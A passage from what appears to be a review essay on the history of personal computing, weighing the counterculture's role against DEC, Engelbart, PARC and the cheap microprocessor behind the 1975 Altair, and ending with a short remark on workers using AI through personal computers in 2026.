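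The dates make it hard to credit the counterculture with the idea of a personal computer. Engelbart wrote of a computer for personal use in 1962. In 1966, two years before Brand's catalogue, DEC was advertising the PDP-8 with pictures of teddy bears, and in one campaign it called the computers "personal machines". Cybernetic ideas also spread without needing the counterculture, through laboratories with military money. *How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design* (Dubberly and Pangaro, 2015) lists Licklider among the people of the Macy conferences. Licklider paraphrased Wiener in his paper, and Engelbart took a term from Ashby.

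*Interactive Computing* objects that Turner's account does not explain why the personal computer appeared when it did. Roberts had no connection with the radical left, and orders for the Altair came from all over the country. This is a strong objection to Brand's claim, in a 1995 article for Time, that "We Owe it All to the Hippies", but a weaker one to Turner, who writes mainly about what people took computers to mean. He explains the slogans well, and they helped to sell machines that other people had designed for other reasons.

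### Cheap chips and people who wanted them

The microprocessor is the best explanation for why the personal computer arrived in 1975, the year of the Altair. Xerox already had a far better personal computer in 1973, but each one cost thirty times as much as an Altair, and no change in philosophy could have removed that difference in price.

Thousands of people sent money to Albuquerque for the Altair, a computer operated by switches, and its low price was only part of the reason. *Interactive Computing* attributes their interest to DEC's machines and time-sharing, which had given many people a taste for programming. They often lost access when they left university, or had to borrow time on an office computer after hours. Many of them wanted to play. In November 1969, the program library of DEC's users' society listed 37 games and demonstrations alongside 58 scientific and engineering programs.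 DEC published a book of games in BASIC in 1973, and it went through three printings.

The essay goes a little too far when it says that Engelbart and Kay had no practical impact on the personal computers of the 1970s. This is right about the Altair, whose users had no mouse or screen, but the Alto was also a personal computer of the 1970s, and Apple took much from PARC for the Macintosh of 1984. People came to own computers because of hobbyists and cheap chips, but the way they use them, by pointing at documents on a screen, came mostly from laboratories that ARPA or Xerox paid for.

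### A thinking machine on the desk

Workers in 2026 use artificial intelligence mostly through the personal computer and its descendant, the smartphone. Licklider expected computers to help people think first and to think for themselves later, and one product now serves both aims. An employee can ask it to plot a graph, which Licklider wanted computers to do, or to suggest a hypothesis, which he had reserved for people.
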